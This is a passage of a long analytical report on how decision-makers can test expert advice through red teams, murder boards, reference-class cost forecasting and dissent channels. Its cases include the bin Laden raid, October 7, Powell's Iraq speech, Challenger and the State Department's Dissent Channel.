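Whether this criticism is fair depends on which job the team was doing, and the accounts differ. The Associated Press (2011), reporting on a documentary, describes a team of terrorism experts whom Obama brought in at the last minute to take a fresh look at the evidence. They had more doubts than the original analysts, mainly because they did not believe bin Laden would risk having so many visitors. If they were free to reach any conclusion, their estimate was independent and deserved as much weight as anyone's. A third version, from Bob Woodward and quoted in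 emptywheel's *WH Stenographer*, attributes a figure of about 40 per cent to Michael Leiter, the head of the National Counterterrorism Center. A president who hears only that "the red team says 40" can't tell how to treat the number, because he doesn't know what the team was asked to do.

The executive also needs to know whether the review team saw any new evidence. Averaging makes sense here because the advisers had the same evidence. Morell put their differences down to past experience, and he had been cautious himself because he remembered Iraq. Friedman and Zeckhauser contrast this with a case in which two analysts both start by thinking that a war has a 5 per cent chance. One learns of secret arms imports and goes up to 30 per cent. The other learns of large air exercises and goes up to 40. If each had known what the other knew, both would have gone higher, to about 84 per cent if the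 two facts are independent signs of war. So a review team normally needs its own sources to justify a figure outside the range the executive has already heard.

Obama ordered the raid, which took place three days after the late review, and bin Laden was there. The red team had thought his presence less likely than not, but one event can't show that its estimate of 40 per cent was unreasonable. The raid's success also doesn't prove that it was a reasonable risk, as Friedman and Zeckhauser observe in another paper. The team may have lowered Obama's own estimate, but he was willing to act at about even odds, so its doubts didn't change his decision. A review three days before an operation can still stop it, but leaves hardly any time to collect evidence on a doubt such as the one about the visitors.

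### Israel's review unit and the October 7 attack

Israeli military intelligence failed to foresee the Egyptian and Syrian attack of October 1973. A commission of inquiry recommended changes, and the army set up a unit called Ipcha Mistabra (roughly, "the opposite is true") to challenge its own intelligence assessments. A popular film turned the idea into a "tenth man" who must disagree whenever nine others agree, but that rule is partly fiction.

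In September 2023, shortly before Hamas's 7 October attack, the prevailing view in Israel was that Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza. The head of the Israeli military's Devil's Advocate Unit disputed this four times in a week, according to a letter he wrote that December, quoted in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. He sent notes to military and political decision-makers on 21 and 26 September and spoke at two intelligence meetings, one attended by the head of military intelligence. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival, was recovering.

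He was right on the central point, and his readers did not act on it. But he reasoned from Hamas's motives, and the passages quoted in the press give no date, place or method. A minister who believed him would not have known whether to expect rockets or thousands of men crossing the border fence. She could still have asked what other evidence supported his view. Surveillance soldiers at the border had been reporting signs of an attack, which the army misread or ignored.

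Investigators have not settled why the warnings had so little effect. The Israeli military published an internal review in February 2025 (Roll, 2025, *Who Should Provide Strategic Warning to Israel?*). Roni Numa, a retired general assigned to investigate the failures, blamed reliance on technology (Israel National News, 2026, *October 7th massacre*). In October 2026, Israel was still waiting for a state commission of inquiry (Helm, 2026, *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*). No inquiry seems to have published a finding on how readers handled the unit's notes.

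Some writers point to the unit's decline. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures* reports that it had shrunk to a handful of staff, and Bar (2024), in *7 October*, adds that the army had lowered its commander's rank. A junior officer's dissent is easy to set aside. However, *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) emphasizes political leaders more, because their worldviews and priorities help determine whether they challenge, discount or ignore the warnings they receive. If that is the main explanation, a bigger unit under a general might have done no better.

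### When everyone expects an objection

Readers know that a separate review team's job is to disagree, so they learn little from the fact that it disagrees. Suppose that 5 per cent of an agency's major assessments are wrong, and that one team objects to 90 per cent of the wrong ones and 80 per cent of the right ones. Its objection raises the chance that an assessment is wrong from 5 per cent to only 5.6 per cent. A more selective team objects to 60 per cent of the wrong assessments and 10 per cent of the right ones. Its objection raises the chance to 24 per cent, which is enough to justify a second look.

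The first unit catches more of the errors. But its objections are useful only to a reader who can judge which ones are sound, and an executive who depends on briefings often can't.

CIA officials raised a similar worry in the 1970s. The agency had also failed to foresee the 1973 war, and Colby asked his staff for a permanent way to challenge the majority view. Marchio tells the story from declassified memos. George Carver, who supervised the officers in charge of national estimates, granted that majorities are sometimes wrong but thought it "rash" to assume that they always are. One of those officers asked what policymakers should do with a contrary position that the agencies had no reason to believe. In February 1975 General Samuel Wilson proposed a compromise in which the agencies would normally appoint a devil's advocate only for a paper that was unusually important or controversial, or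 would do serious harm if it was wrong. The advocate would be a senior officer and would stay with the paper throughout. This would have kept objections rare enough to be worth noticing, but Marchio found no record that Colby acted on the proposal.

Colby's staff had also noticed that managers were happiest with the options least likely to really affect their work. Marchio considers the CIA's later Red Cell a success and says it closely resembles the designs that the agencies of 1974 were most likely to accept. That resemblance may mean that the Red Cell, too, was unlikely to affect managers' work much.

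### Who has to answer

Gerber served in 2012 and 2013 on the red team of US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East. The command's plans assumed that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban after NATO's mission ended and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon collapse. Her team challenged both assumptions. The planners accepted that the team might be right, but they had no orders to write plans for those cases and no duty to show them to the people who would decide. The Taliban took Kabul in 2021, and Assad stayed in power until December 2024. Gerber is judging her own team's work and picked two examples where it was right, but her explanation of why the command did not act is specific and believable.

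A review team can prove that a problem exists and still fail to get it fixed. Zenko told the Council on Foreign Relations about a US aviation security team, formed in 1995, whose six or seven members consistently smuggled weapons and explosives past airport screeners. The team reported this to the Federal Aviation Administration, which did little to make the airlines improve.

Gerber's remedy is to require commanders to see the red team's findings and planners to explain in writing why they set any aside. Written replies would also help an executive who can't judge the subject herself, because, as Goldman suggested, a novice can learn something from whether one expert answers another's objections. In September 2023, for example, a reply would have had to state the evidence that Hamas wanted quiet. Staff could meet the requirement with a stock sentence, so somebody has to read the replies.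 A team that objects to everything would also take up too much of its colleagues' time, which is another reason to keep its objections few.

The US military has been moving away from separate review teams. The Army founded a school for red teams in 2004 and closed it in 2021. Many commands kept teams that imitate the enemy but disbanded the ones that questioned the commands' own plans.

### Little beyond case histories

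Nobody appears to have compared real decisions made with a separate review team to similar decisions made without one. *Maximize Your Returns*, an article from the US Army War College, concludes that trained red-team members improve "overall mission success", but its evidence is doctrine, historical cases and interviews. In 1982 a CIA review panel recommended experimenting with devil's advocacy on one or two subjects, but Marchio reports no result. Gerber wants the teams back, but also thinks the Defense Department should study which kinds work and under what conditions.

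Warnings that came true are also more likely to enter the public record. If the Israeli officer or his predecessors wrote similar notes about wars that never came, newspapers had little reason to print them, so we can't tell whether the unit was usually right or had been raising false alarms.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is a set of military wargames that tested RAID, software that predicted the enemy's moves and recommended a plan. *Validation of Information Fusion* (2016) describes the design. The commander had four human assistants in some games and RAID in others. His opponents were five or six retired officers who could do whatever they liked. They sat apart from him, did not know whether he had RAID, and said in interviews afterwards that they had been unable to tell. The researchers scored each game on the commander's progress towards his objective, enemy losses, his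 own losses and harm to civilians.

*Predicting Enemy's Actions Improves Commander Decision-Making* (2016) reports that commanders did better with RAID. The commanders said it predicted the enemy's movements more accurately and its plans showed them why timing mattered. This is some evidence that a good picture of the adversary improves results, and it is at the highest of the four outcome levels, though only in a game. But the commanders had to follow the software's general recommendations, so the experiment can't separate the value of the predictions from the value of the plan. RAID also replaced a staff, whereas a red cell criticises one. Researchers could use the same design to test a human red team by giving half the commanders its critique of their plan and having all of them play opponents who don't know which commanders received it.

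## Murder boards and questioning before the decision

A murder board is a panel that attacks a proposal, or the person presenting it, as harshly as it can before the real audience hears the case. It questions the people behind the plan face to face, whereas a red cell usually works apart from them. The name comes from the Pentagon, but in NASA's account Hans Mark, who directed its Ames Research Center from 1969 to 1977, developed the idea from an earlier kind of expert group called a tiger team.

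In *Kill It with Fire*, a book about managing old computer systems, Bellotti describes how a murder board works. Someone presents a plan to a panel of experts, who challenge its assumptions and look for holes. They are trying to kill the idea, which takes more effort than pointing out flaws. Bellotti thinks murder boards suit only a few situations and should always come before an extremely stressful event.

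Who sits on the board depends on the event. A board reviewing a change to a satellite's operations might include specialists in the system under review and every system connected to it, who are expected to voice even a slight suspicion. Before a Senate confirmation hearing, the panel plays the senators and asks the questions the nominee would least like to answer. Political candidates rehearse for debates in the same way, and officers can do so before briefing a senior commander. The practice is so familiar in Washington that in 2010 a member of Congress asked Dick Fuld, the former head of Lehman Brothers, whether he had set up a murder board to prepare for his testimony on the bank's collapse. Fuld didn't know the term, and said he had not set one up after another member explained what it meant.

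### Rehearsing the briefer or testing the briefing

Suppose the staff officer who wants to buy ten ambulances faces a murder board before he briefs the head of the health service. A panel member asks why the new ambulances should last eight years when the old ones lasted seven. If the board's job is to prepare him, someone suggests that he mention improvements in engine design, and he practises the answer until he can give it without hesitating. A board with the power to stop the proposal can instead send him to look up when the service retired its earlier vehicles, and he may come back recommending a lease.

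In both cases the executive hears a ready answer from a confident officer. Rehearsal also removes one of her few clues. Goldman thought a novice could learn something from how well an expert handles objections. If the officer had been unprepared and stumbled over the service life, she would have known where to look.

A rehearsal can make a briefing more accurate if the briefer finds he has no good answer to a question and drops the claim. But he has a strong incentive to come up with an answer instead, especially if the hearing is the next day and he has no time to collect more evidence.

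An invented example shows how much the board's powers matter. Suppose 30 out of 100 proposals have a serious flaw. A board that only rehearses briefers lets all 100 through, so the executive faces a 30 per cent chance that any given proposal is flawed, and all of them now sound good. A board that stops 60 per cent of the flawed proposals and 10 per cent of the sound ones lets through 12 flawed and 63 sound proposals, which cuts the chance of a flaw to 16 per cent.

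She can't tell from a single briefing which kind of board it went through, but she can ask how many proposals the board stopped or changed last year. If the answer is none, she should assume the board rehearses people. A high number is only weakly reassuring, since a board that rejected a quarter of all proposals at random would leave the share of flawed ones at 30 per cent. She would learn more from seeing the questions the briefer could not answer and what he did about them.

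No published experiment appears to have compared briefings that went before a murder board with similar ones that did not.

### Powell's questions

An executive can also do the questioning herself. In written testimony to a Senate committee, *Intelligence Reform* (Powell, 2004), Colin Powell said his rule for his intelligence officers was to tell him what they knew, then what they did not know, and then what they thought was most likely to happen. In a later article, quoted at length in *Colin Powell on information for decision making* (2012), he added that they should always distinguish which was which. In *A Former Presidential Briefer Rethinks Truth to Power*, Beth Sanner, who briefed President Trump in his first term, calls a very similar formula a "mantra" of the intelligence agencies.

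In the invented case of Norland, an analyst following the rule would say that she knows about 40 mines were at the northern base on 2 May, doesn't know whether the navy has orders to lay them, and thinks a closure of the strait is likely. An executive who has never seen a satellite image could then ask what it would take to find out about the orders, and whether she would still expect a closure if the navy had no such orders.

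Powell expected staff who said they knew something to be reasonably sure that the facts were corroborated. Ideally, they would know where the facts came from and be able to confirm them with several sources. If they had less than that, they could still say they knew something if they told him why they were sure and how sure they were. He also welcomed hunches, as long as nobody presented them as facts.

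He wrote that he became wary when someone attached a phrase such as "as best I can tell" to a fact. That reaction is sensible, but it could work against the rule, because staff who notice it have a reason to leave such phrases out. Qualifications can also disappear for more innocent reasons. When US agencies published an unclassified paper on Iraq's weapons in October 2002, many sentences that had begun with "we judge" or "we assess" in the secret version became flat statements. The official in charge said he had wanted to avoid "we" because he did not know whose name would be on the paper.

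The rule also relies on the briefer to put each claim in the right category. In September 2002 George Tenet, the CIA's director, told senators that "we know" Iraq had developed mobile units for producing biological agents. If Powell had asked him that month what he knew, Tenet would presumably have included the mobile units.

### Four days at the CIA

Powell had used his rule for years when he prepared his speech to the United Nations. In an interview published as *Colin Powell* (Breslow, 2016), he said the White House had handed him a draft that he and his staff could not trace to its evidence. He asked for a delay, but Bush had already announced the date. That left about four days, which Powell spent in a CIA conference room with 50 intelligence staff, according to MPR News' *Powell says U.S. was "dead wrong" about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction* (2006).

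It was an unusually thorough murder board. The man who would give the speech asked the questions himself and could cut anything. He said they threw out a lot of material that lacked two or three sources. One State Department official remembered a firm rule against single-source claims, but a CIA analyst and another official had never heard of it.

The questioning removed many bad claims. The State Department's intelligence bureau marked 38 items in the 31 January draft as weak or unsubstantiated, and the drafters dropped or corrected 28 of them. But on 3 February the bureau still objected to four of the points it had considered most serious, including the repeated use of "we know that" for things informants had said.

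The claim about mobile plants stayed in the speech because it seemed to meet Powell's test. The speech cited four human sources for it, more than many other claims had. But the test was based on the number of sources, and almost all the reports came from Curveball. Another of the four was an Iraqi major whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had already declared a fabricator. An official from that agency who knew about the warning attended the meetings on 2 and 3 February but said nothing, because the draft did not identify the major and the official did not realise he was one of the sources.

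The only American official who had met Curveball was a Defense Department employee working at the CIA. He read the section on biological weapons two or three days before the speech and emailed his doubts about the sources. A superior offered to discuss them, but wrote that the war would happen "regardless of what Curve Ball said or didn't say". The superior took no further action and later explained that he thought the analysts already knew about these concerns. Powell never heard about them. He told the Los Angeles Times, for *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*, that Tenet and his top deputies had personally assured him the intelligence on the mobile plants was "solid". The German officer who supervised the case told the newspaper that his service had always said the intelligence was unproven.

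Powell could have questioned the CIA's weapons analysts for another week and heard the same answer, because they believed Curveball. To test his account, somebody had to question him directly or check records of where he had been. The CIA did not interview him until March 2004. He could not explain why satellite images showed a six-foot wall across the path that he said the trailers used.

Analysts had known about the wall since 2001, but they supposed it might be a temporary structure put up to deceive American satellites and set the problem aside. Powell could have judged this evidence himself, unlike the tolerances of aluminium tubes, because understanding that a lorry can't drive through a wall takes no knowledge of biology. He might have learned of the wall by asking for the best evidence against each source, although an analyst who had already explained it away might not have mentioned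 it.

Asking who had met Curveball would have been safer, because the answer did not depend on anyone's judgment. Only one American had met him, once, and had come away worried. That answer would have shown Powell how little support the claim had, though it would not have proved that Curveball was lying.

Powell said that Bush had decided on military action in mid-January, before the sessions began, but the sessions could still have kept a false claim out of the case the United States made to the world.

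### Checking the estimate instead of the briefer

Large public projects provide better evidence on outside checks, because their forecast costs can be compared with their final costs. One check governments use is an independent cost estimate, a second estimate from a team that does not answer to the project's sponsor. US law requires one for major weapons programmes before important decisions.

Gateway reviews, which the British government introduced in about 2001, are closer to a murder board. Before each major decision, reviewers from outside the project spend a few days reading documents and interviewing staff, then report to the official responsible for the project. That official usually wants the project to go ahead, so a minister who hears only that it has "been through a gateway review" should ask to see the report.

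How much these two checks reduce errors in cost or schedule is hard to measure. If an independent team finds that a ship will cost twice its budget, the government may cancel or redesign it, so nobody learns what the original would have cost. Governments also tend to choose their largest and riskiest projects for review, and those might overrun more even if the reviews help.

Reference-class forecasting is easier to evaluate. The forecaster finds similar projects that have already finished, works out how far their costs exceeded the estimates, and places the new project somewhere in that range. If planners think a bridge will cost £100 million, and similar bridges cost 38 per cent more than planned on average, the forecaster would put the likely cost at £138 million without knowing anything about steel or foundations. The government would usually have to set aside more than that to be more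 than 50 per cent sure of staying within budget.

Britain made the method compulsory for large projects in 2003. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park 2021), a study of 107 major projects, found that the average British overrun fell from 38 per cent before the change to 5 per cent afterwards. British projects also beat their target for finishing within budget by 12 per cent, while projects in the United States, where the method had not caught on, missed theirs by 17 per cent.

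This is a large improvement, but the projects may not have become any cheaper. If the bridge costs £145 million, it has overrun the planners' estimate by 45 per cent and the adjusted estimate by only 5 per cent. The executive still benefits, because she learns the likely cost while she can still reject the project. Park notes that a more generous budget can also tempt people to spend it.

Park could not check the 38 per cent figure, which comes from an earlier Treasury study of large public projects, because departments had not kept the original records. Gateway reviews began at about the same time as reference-class forecasting and may explain some of the improvement. The comparison with the United States helps rule out causes that affected both countries, such as better building methods, but not other British reforms.

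Other studies mostly support the method. *Reference class forecasting*, by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, reviews 61 articles. Researchers using data on 420 completed buildings in Turkey found that the method improved cost forecasts. A related study found it the most accurate method early in a project, though statistical models did better once the design was finished. In Iceland, where transport forecasts were already fairly accurate, another researcher saw no clear reason to adopt the method. Many of the favourable results come from applying it to projects whose costs were already known. Park points out that such tests can't show what happens when planners know that someone will adjust their figures.

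Planners might respond by lowering their estimates. If the bridge's planners say £90 million instead of £100 million, adding 38 per cent gives £124 million, and a bridge that costs £138 million is 11 per cent over budget again. Bent Flyvbjerg, who brought the method into urban planning, doubted it would help much where planners deliberately understate costs to win approval. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who helped originate the idea, thought it could work even then, provided an independent agency did the checking. Park's results fit Kahneman's view better, but nobody knows how many of the earlier British estimates were dishonest.

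Some critics deny that bias is the main problem, arguing that complexity and honest error explain many overruns and that estimators can also be too pessimistic. Reference-class forecasting can also fail. *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* followed a project to replace Denmark's railway signals, which was budgeted at 23.6 billion kroner and failed to meet its objectives despite using the method. The study concludes that people with their own interests shape every estimate, including this kind. Someone must choose which past projects count as similar, and a sponsor can always claim that their project is different.

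These results don't show that murder boards work, because reference-class forecasting doesn't depend on the briefer's answers or how well the briefer has rehearsed them. The method also requires many finished cases with known outcomes, which exist for bridges but hardly for secret weapons programmes. But a murder board or an executive can still ask how similar cases turned out. For Curveball, they could have asked how often informants had told the truth when American officers could not question them. The CIA might not have been able to answer. In his 2004 testimony, Powell complained that the agencies made thousands of judgments a year and almost never rigorously checked which had been right, or whether they had trusted a bad source too much.

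## Dissent channels and the protection of people who disagree

The one American official who had met Curveball emailed his doubts to a superior before Powell's speech, and they went no further. Dissent channels let staff in his position send a disagreement over their superiors' heads, with a promise that nobody will punish them for it. The State Department has had one since 1971, but he worked for the Defense Department, which had none. An attempt in Congress to create one there failed in 2019.

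### The route of a message

The State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998), a chapter of its staff manual, limits the channel to American citizens on the regular staff. Contractors, retired diplomats and foreign employees may not use it, although foreign employees often know their country better than the Americans they work for. A message must concern foreign policy, and the author should already have tried the normal routes. It then goes through these steps:

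1. The author writes a telegram or memo and marks it "Dissent Channel". No supervisor has to see or approve it. If the author gives it to the ambassador to send, the ambassador must do so promptly, whatever he thinks of it.
2. The Policy Planning Staff, a small office that works directly for the secretary of state, receives the message. It immediately sends copies to the secretary, the deputy secretary and three other officials.
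3. The planning staff acknowledge the message within two working days.
4. They send a substantive reply, normally within 30 to 60 working days. One of the officials who received a copy, the chair of a staff forum for new ideas, checks that the reply follows the rules.

The manual forbids any penalty for using the channel. Managers may not hold a message against its author in a performance review, and anyone who retaliates or reveals the author's name faces discipline. The department's inspector general investigates complaints. The channel is confidential but not anonymous. The standard format begins with the author's name and post, so the most senior people in the department know who disagrees with them.

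A reply after sixty working days, or twelve weeks, would have been useless to Powell, who had about four days to check his speech. His copy of the dissent message could have arrived in time, though. Nobody has to decide whether the message's author is right, and the author can't appeal.

### From Cambodia to the closing of USAID

People usually trace the State Department's Dissent Channel to the Vietnam War. Langbart (2017), in *The Dissent Channel of the Department of State*, agrees that the war played a part but calls the channel a direct outgrowth of management reforms in 1970. That year, more than 50 diplomats signed a letter to William Rogers, the secretary of state, opposing the invasion of Cambodia. After the letter leaked, President Nixon telephoned a senior official in the middle of the night to demand that the department fire the signers, but it refused.

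The American Foreign Service Association (AFSA), the diplomats' union, says the channel was meant to keep dissent out of the press. William Macomber, who ran the reforms, said dissent was important but "we want to keep it in the house". The channel has therefore always served both to inform the secretary and to contain the disagreement. The first instructions, in November 1971, did not require anyone to act on a message. Officers in the staff forum objected, and by April 1972 the department had made the planning staff responsible for replying.

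Counts of the Dissent Channel's use conflict. The much-repeated figure of 123 messages in the first four decades looks too low, because the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State’s “Dissent Channel”* (2017) cites internal sources for more than 200 by 1995. Berndt and Holzer, in *The State Department Dissent Channel*, report 404 messages in the department's retired files and an average of almost nine a year between 1972 and 2017. Their count is probably the best, because Berndt is a historian at the department and Holzer used to oversee the channel. The department had about 25,000 diplomats and civil servants in 2017, so nine messages a year is about one for every 2,800 people.

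The largest message came in January 2017, when about 1,000 employees signed an objection to President Trump's ban on travel from seven mainly Muslim countries. They passed the draft around electronically, which made it almost impossible to keep confidential, and it leaked. Sean Spicer, the White House press secretary, said the signers "should either get with the program or they can go". The administration does not appear to have changed its policy because of the message.

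In 2025 a group of diplomats used the channel to oppose the dismantling of USAID, the US foreign aid agency. They argued that stopping aid would endanger national security and American staff, worsen humanitarian crises and break laws that protect federal employees. According to AFSA's magazine, The Foreign Service Journal (2026), the message led to congressional inquiries and closer scrutiny of the decision. The administration dismantled the agency anyway. AFSA gave ten of the dissenters an award, and one of them, Andrea Capellán, said that the secretary of state had publicly denied that their message existed. Another, Eric Burkett, said he was proud to have signed the message, "no matter how fruitless it appears to have been".

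The channel still existed in late 2026, at least on paper. Diplomats need approval before they speak publicly about foreign policy, but the State Department's *Review of official and personal capacity public communications* (2026), revised on 2 September, exempts views sent through the "internal dissent channel".

### Dissents printed in the estimate

Disagreement can also reach an executive inside the briefing. When US intelligence agencies write a joint estimate, an agency that rejects a judgment can include its own view alongside that judgment.

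The October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons contained several such dissents. The State Department's intelligence bureau wrote that the evidence did not make a compelling case that Iraq had a comprehensive programme to acquire nuclear weapons. The Energy Department, whose laboratories employed the government's centrifuge experts, thought the aluminium tubes were probably not for centrifuges, and State agreed. But Energy joined the majority in concluding, from other evidence, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

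Both departments were right about the tubes, and State was right about the programme. Unlike a diplomat's message, their dissents reached readers together with the judgment they disputed. They also carried the authority of a whole department, so no analyst had to risk a career to get them printed. An executive who knew nothing about centrifuges could have noticed that the department with the centrifuge experts disagreed about the tubes, and asked to hear from those experts.

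But she would have had to read that far. In July 2003 a White House official told reporters that President Bush and his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, had not read the whole document, which was about 90 pages long. The public version, also from October 2002, mentioned that "some" specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but it did not name the Energy Department or include the State Department's doubts about the nuclear programme.

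No agency dissented from the judgment that Iraq had biological weapons. The people who doubted Curveball worked in agencies that officially believed him, and an intelligence estimate records only disagreements between agencies. People who disagree with their own agency need a separate channel for dissent.

### Having someone decide who is right

Van Schooten and Schwellenbach reviewed the dissent channels of six US agencies in *Stifling Dissent* (2020), a report for the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. They distinguish channels that only report a disagreement to leaders from channels that also try to resolve it. The State Department's channel only reports disagreements. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees nuclear power plants, has a procedure for resolving them called the differing professional opinion, which it created in 1980, a year after the Three Mile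 Island accident.

An engineer at the commission who thinks, for example, that it has misjudged a plant's earthquake risk can submit a written opinion. A panel of colleagues who were not involved in the original decision examines it, and the engineer can propose one of the members. A senior manager then makes a decision, which the engineer can appeal. The engineer can also ask the commission to publish the dispute, with or without the engineer's name, after managers have removed any sensitive information.

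| | State's Dissent Channel | Dissent in an estimate | Differing professional opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who disagrees | Individual employees | A whole agency | Individual employees |
| Who reads it | The secretary and a few senior officials | Everyone who reads the estimate | The panel and managers, and sometimes the public |
| When leaders see it | Whenever the author sends it | With the judgment it disputes | During and after a review |
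| Must anyone decide who is right? | No | No | Yes |

The commission's procedure is more useful to an executive who can't judge the subject, because other experts examine the objection for her. Van Schooten and Schwellenbach also think such procedures are much more likely to produce a visible change, though they take longer and need more of leaders' time. These procedures work best for technical questions, such as how much shaking a pipe will survive. A panel can't settle whether the United States should support a particular government, because that depends partly on what the president wants to achieve.

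The panel members work for the agency whose decision they review, so they may share its assumptions or hesitate to embarrass it. The commission assessed the programme itself in 2014, and a study it had ordered the year before concluded that leaders' commitment was arguably the most important condition for success. Van Schooten and Schwellenbach could not get enough information to judge whether any of the agencies met that condition. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the panels' verdicts with what later happened at the plants, which would show whether the procedure makes the agency's judgments more accurate.

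### The night before the Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Freezing weather was forecast, and they feared that the rubber seals in the boosters would stiffen and let hot gas escape. They did not want to launch below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 degrees Celsius), the temperature of the coldest previous launch.

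Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, who were responsible for the boosters, challenged this advice in a conference call. Thiokol's managers asked for a break to talk privately. During the break, one of them told the company's head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then withdrew its objection and recommended a launch in writing. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

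The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the officials who made the final decision to launch did not know about the argument or Thiokol's original recommendation. The Marshall managers had considered the matter closed once the company changed its advice, so their superiors knew only that the contractor supported the launch. The commission's chairman, William Rogers, had set up the Dissent Channel 15 years earlier.

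The engineers had little data on cold launches and could not calculate how likely the seals were to fail, so an official who heard them might still have approved the launch. But he would have learned that NASA was about to launch in colder weather than ever before and that the people who knew the seals best were against it, both of which he could understand without knowing anything about rubber.

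A channel like the State Department's could have helped if an engineer had been able to use it to reach the top officials that night. But the engineers worked for a contractor, and State's channel excludes contractors. After the accident, NASA set up a reporting system limited to safety. It added a broader process for resolving disagreements only after the loss of Columbia in 2003. Before approving the launch, the senior official could more simply have asked the managers whether anyone had recommended against it that week and, if so, why they no longer did.

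### What a message means, and what silence means

A dissent is more useful to an executive if sending it takes some effort or risk, because otherwise people will object to policies they merely dislike. But if it takes too much, even people with excellent evidence will keep quiet.

Suppose that 20 per cent of an organisation's policies have a serious flaw that somebody on the staff has noticed.

| What a message costs its author | Chance of a message about a flawed policy | Chance of a message about a sound policy | Chance of a flaw after a message | Chance of a flaw after silence |
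|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 60% | 27% | 6% |
| Some effort and goodwill | 60% | 5% | 75% | 10% |
| Probably a career | 5% | 0.2% | 86% | 19% |

When dissent carries no penalty, a message barely changes the odds that the policy is flawed, much as with a review team that objects to almost everything. When the penalty is moderate, a message means that the policy is probably flawed, and silence halves the chance of a flaw. When dissent is likely to end a career, a message is a very strong warning, but the executive will hardly ever get one. Silence then leaves the chance of a flaw at 19 per cent, almost where it started, so an executive who has frightened her staff is wrong to take their silence for agreement.

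People who use the State Department's dissent channel have always risked moderate harm to their reputations, even when nobody retaliates. Van Schooten and Schwellenbach report that colleagues may think a dissenter is arrogant, is showing off, or has failed to persuade anyone by normal means. Joseph Cassidy, a former diplomat, advised a colleague against using the channel unless "this is the issue of her career". The risk to reputation probably discourages some frivolous messages.

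The risk of dissenting also depends on what the author has to lose, which has little to do with the strength of the argument. American diplomats must leave the service if they go too long without promotion. A young officer with good evidence may therefore stay silent, while someone who retires next month can send a weak complaint with little risk to their career. The executive should still examine the reasons in a message, however brave its author seems.

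A long list of signatures can also mislead the secretary. When 1,000 people sign the same text, each runs less risk than a lone author, and many may have relied on the drafters' account of the facts. By Goldman's reasoning, the thousandth signature adds very little evidence that the argument is correct. The secretary can still use the list to learn how many of the people who must carry out the policy object to it.

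An executive can also look for signs of disagreement outside the dissent channel. The Congressional Research Service lists four things diplomats do when given a policy they oppose: follow orders, ask for a post the policy does not affect, use the dissent channel, or resign. Three diplomats who had sent messages against the Iraq war also resigned over it. A sudden rise in requests to leave an office may be a sign of trouble there even when no one has filed a dissent.

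### How well the promise has held

Van Schooten and Schwellenbach describe two cases in which investigators confirmed reprisals. Arthur Purcell, a labour officer in Australia, sent messages critical of the Australian government. In 1978 a State Department board found that the ambassador had retaliated against him and helped push him into retirement. The board removed several poor ratings from Purcell's file but imposed no penalty, and the ambassador stayed for another three years. In 1994 two diplomats in Dublin opposed a visa for the leader of Sinn Féin, the political wing of the Irish Republican Army. The inspector general confirmed that the ambassador, Jean Kennedy Smith, had punished them for it. The secretary of state reprimanded her, but she kept her job.

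The treatment of Thomas Boyatt was more ambiguous. He led the department's work on Cyprus in 1974, when a coup there was followed by a Turkish invasion, and he sent a message arguing that US policy had failed to prevent a foreseeable disaster. Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, soon removed him from the post, but Boyatt later became an ambassador. When a congressional committee demanded the message, Kissinger persuaded it to accept a document that mixed passages by Boyatt with other people's writing. Kissinger said this protected diplomats who had written in confidence, but it also made it harder for Congress to see what Boyatt had told him.

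The two confirmed cases in half a century may undercount retaliation, because the inspector general does not keep a separate count of complaints about the channel, and a manager can punish someone by recommending another person for a good post. But the inspector general did not substantiate the complaints made in 2014 and 2015, and some people who used the channel say nobody retaliated against them. Bethany Milton, the travel-ban message's main author, is one of them, though she believes a colleague did suffer for it.

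The law adds little protection beyond the manual's promise. The federal office that handles whistleblower complaints told Van Schooten and Schwellenbach that nobody had tested whether the law protects people who use a dissent channel. Whistleblowers who object to a policy generally have to show that reasonable people could not disagree about whether it is improper, and few foreign policies are that clear-cut.

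### Pressure in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, dismissed the acting head of the National Intelligence Council and his deputy. The council had recently contradicted the administration's claim that Venezuela's government was directing a criminal gang in the United States. Gabbard's office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence. That August the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, removed the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. The agency's early assessment was that US air strikes had set Iran's nuclear programme back by only a few months, while Trump said they had destroyed it. Officials attributed the removal to a loss of confidence.

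The administration says it is correcting a bias among career officials. If the officials it dismissed had slanted their work, replacing them could make briefings more accurate. Presidents are also entitled to staff who will carry out their policies. But other analysts saw people lose their jobs soon after their offices produced unwelcome findings, and they cannot know whether the same would happen to them. Their silence is therefore weaker evidence that they agree with a briefing, whatever the real reason for the dismissals.

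There is some evidence that staff have drawn this lesson. The best is probably the CIA ombudsman's survey, because the agency ran it itself. It found more employees worried about political influence on analysis, but the public knows about it only from the press. Curlee argues that intelligence staff now see silence as their only protection, though he does not measure this. If he is right, analysts will tend to avoid subjects on which an honest answer could anger the White House. The president would then receive no papers on those subjects and would be unlikely to notice.

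Diplomats report similar pressure. AFSA's *Trust is Gone* (2026) draws on 1,061 responses to a survey of the union's serving members in August and September 2026. Some said that reports from abroad had to match Washington's political views and that unwelcome news went unreported. Some also said that political appointees had been checking up on them online. The survey can't show how common these experiences are, because the union is in open conflict with the administration and unhappy members may have been more likely to answer. But the complaints are not isolated. The union's survey a year earlier, published in AFSA's *New Report Finds U.S. Foreign Service at a Breaking Point*, had already found fear of retaliation among the reasons diplomats gave for reconsidering their careers.

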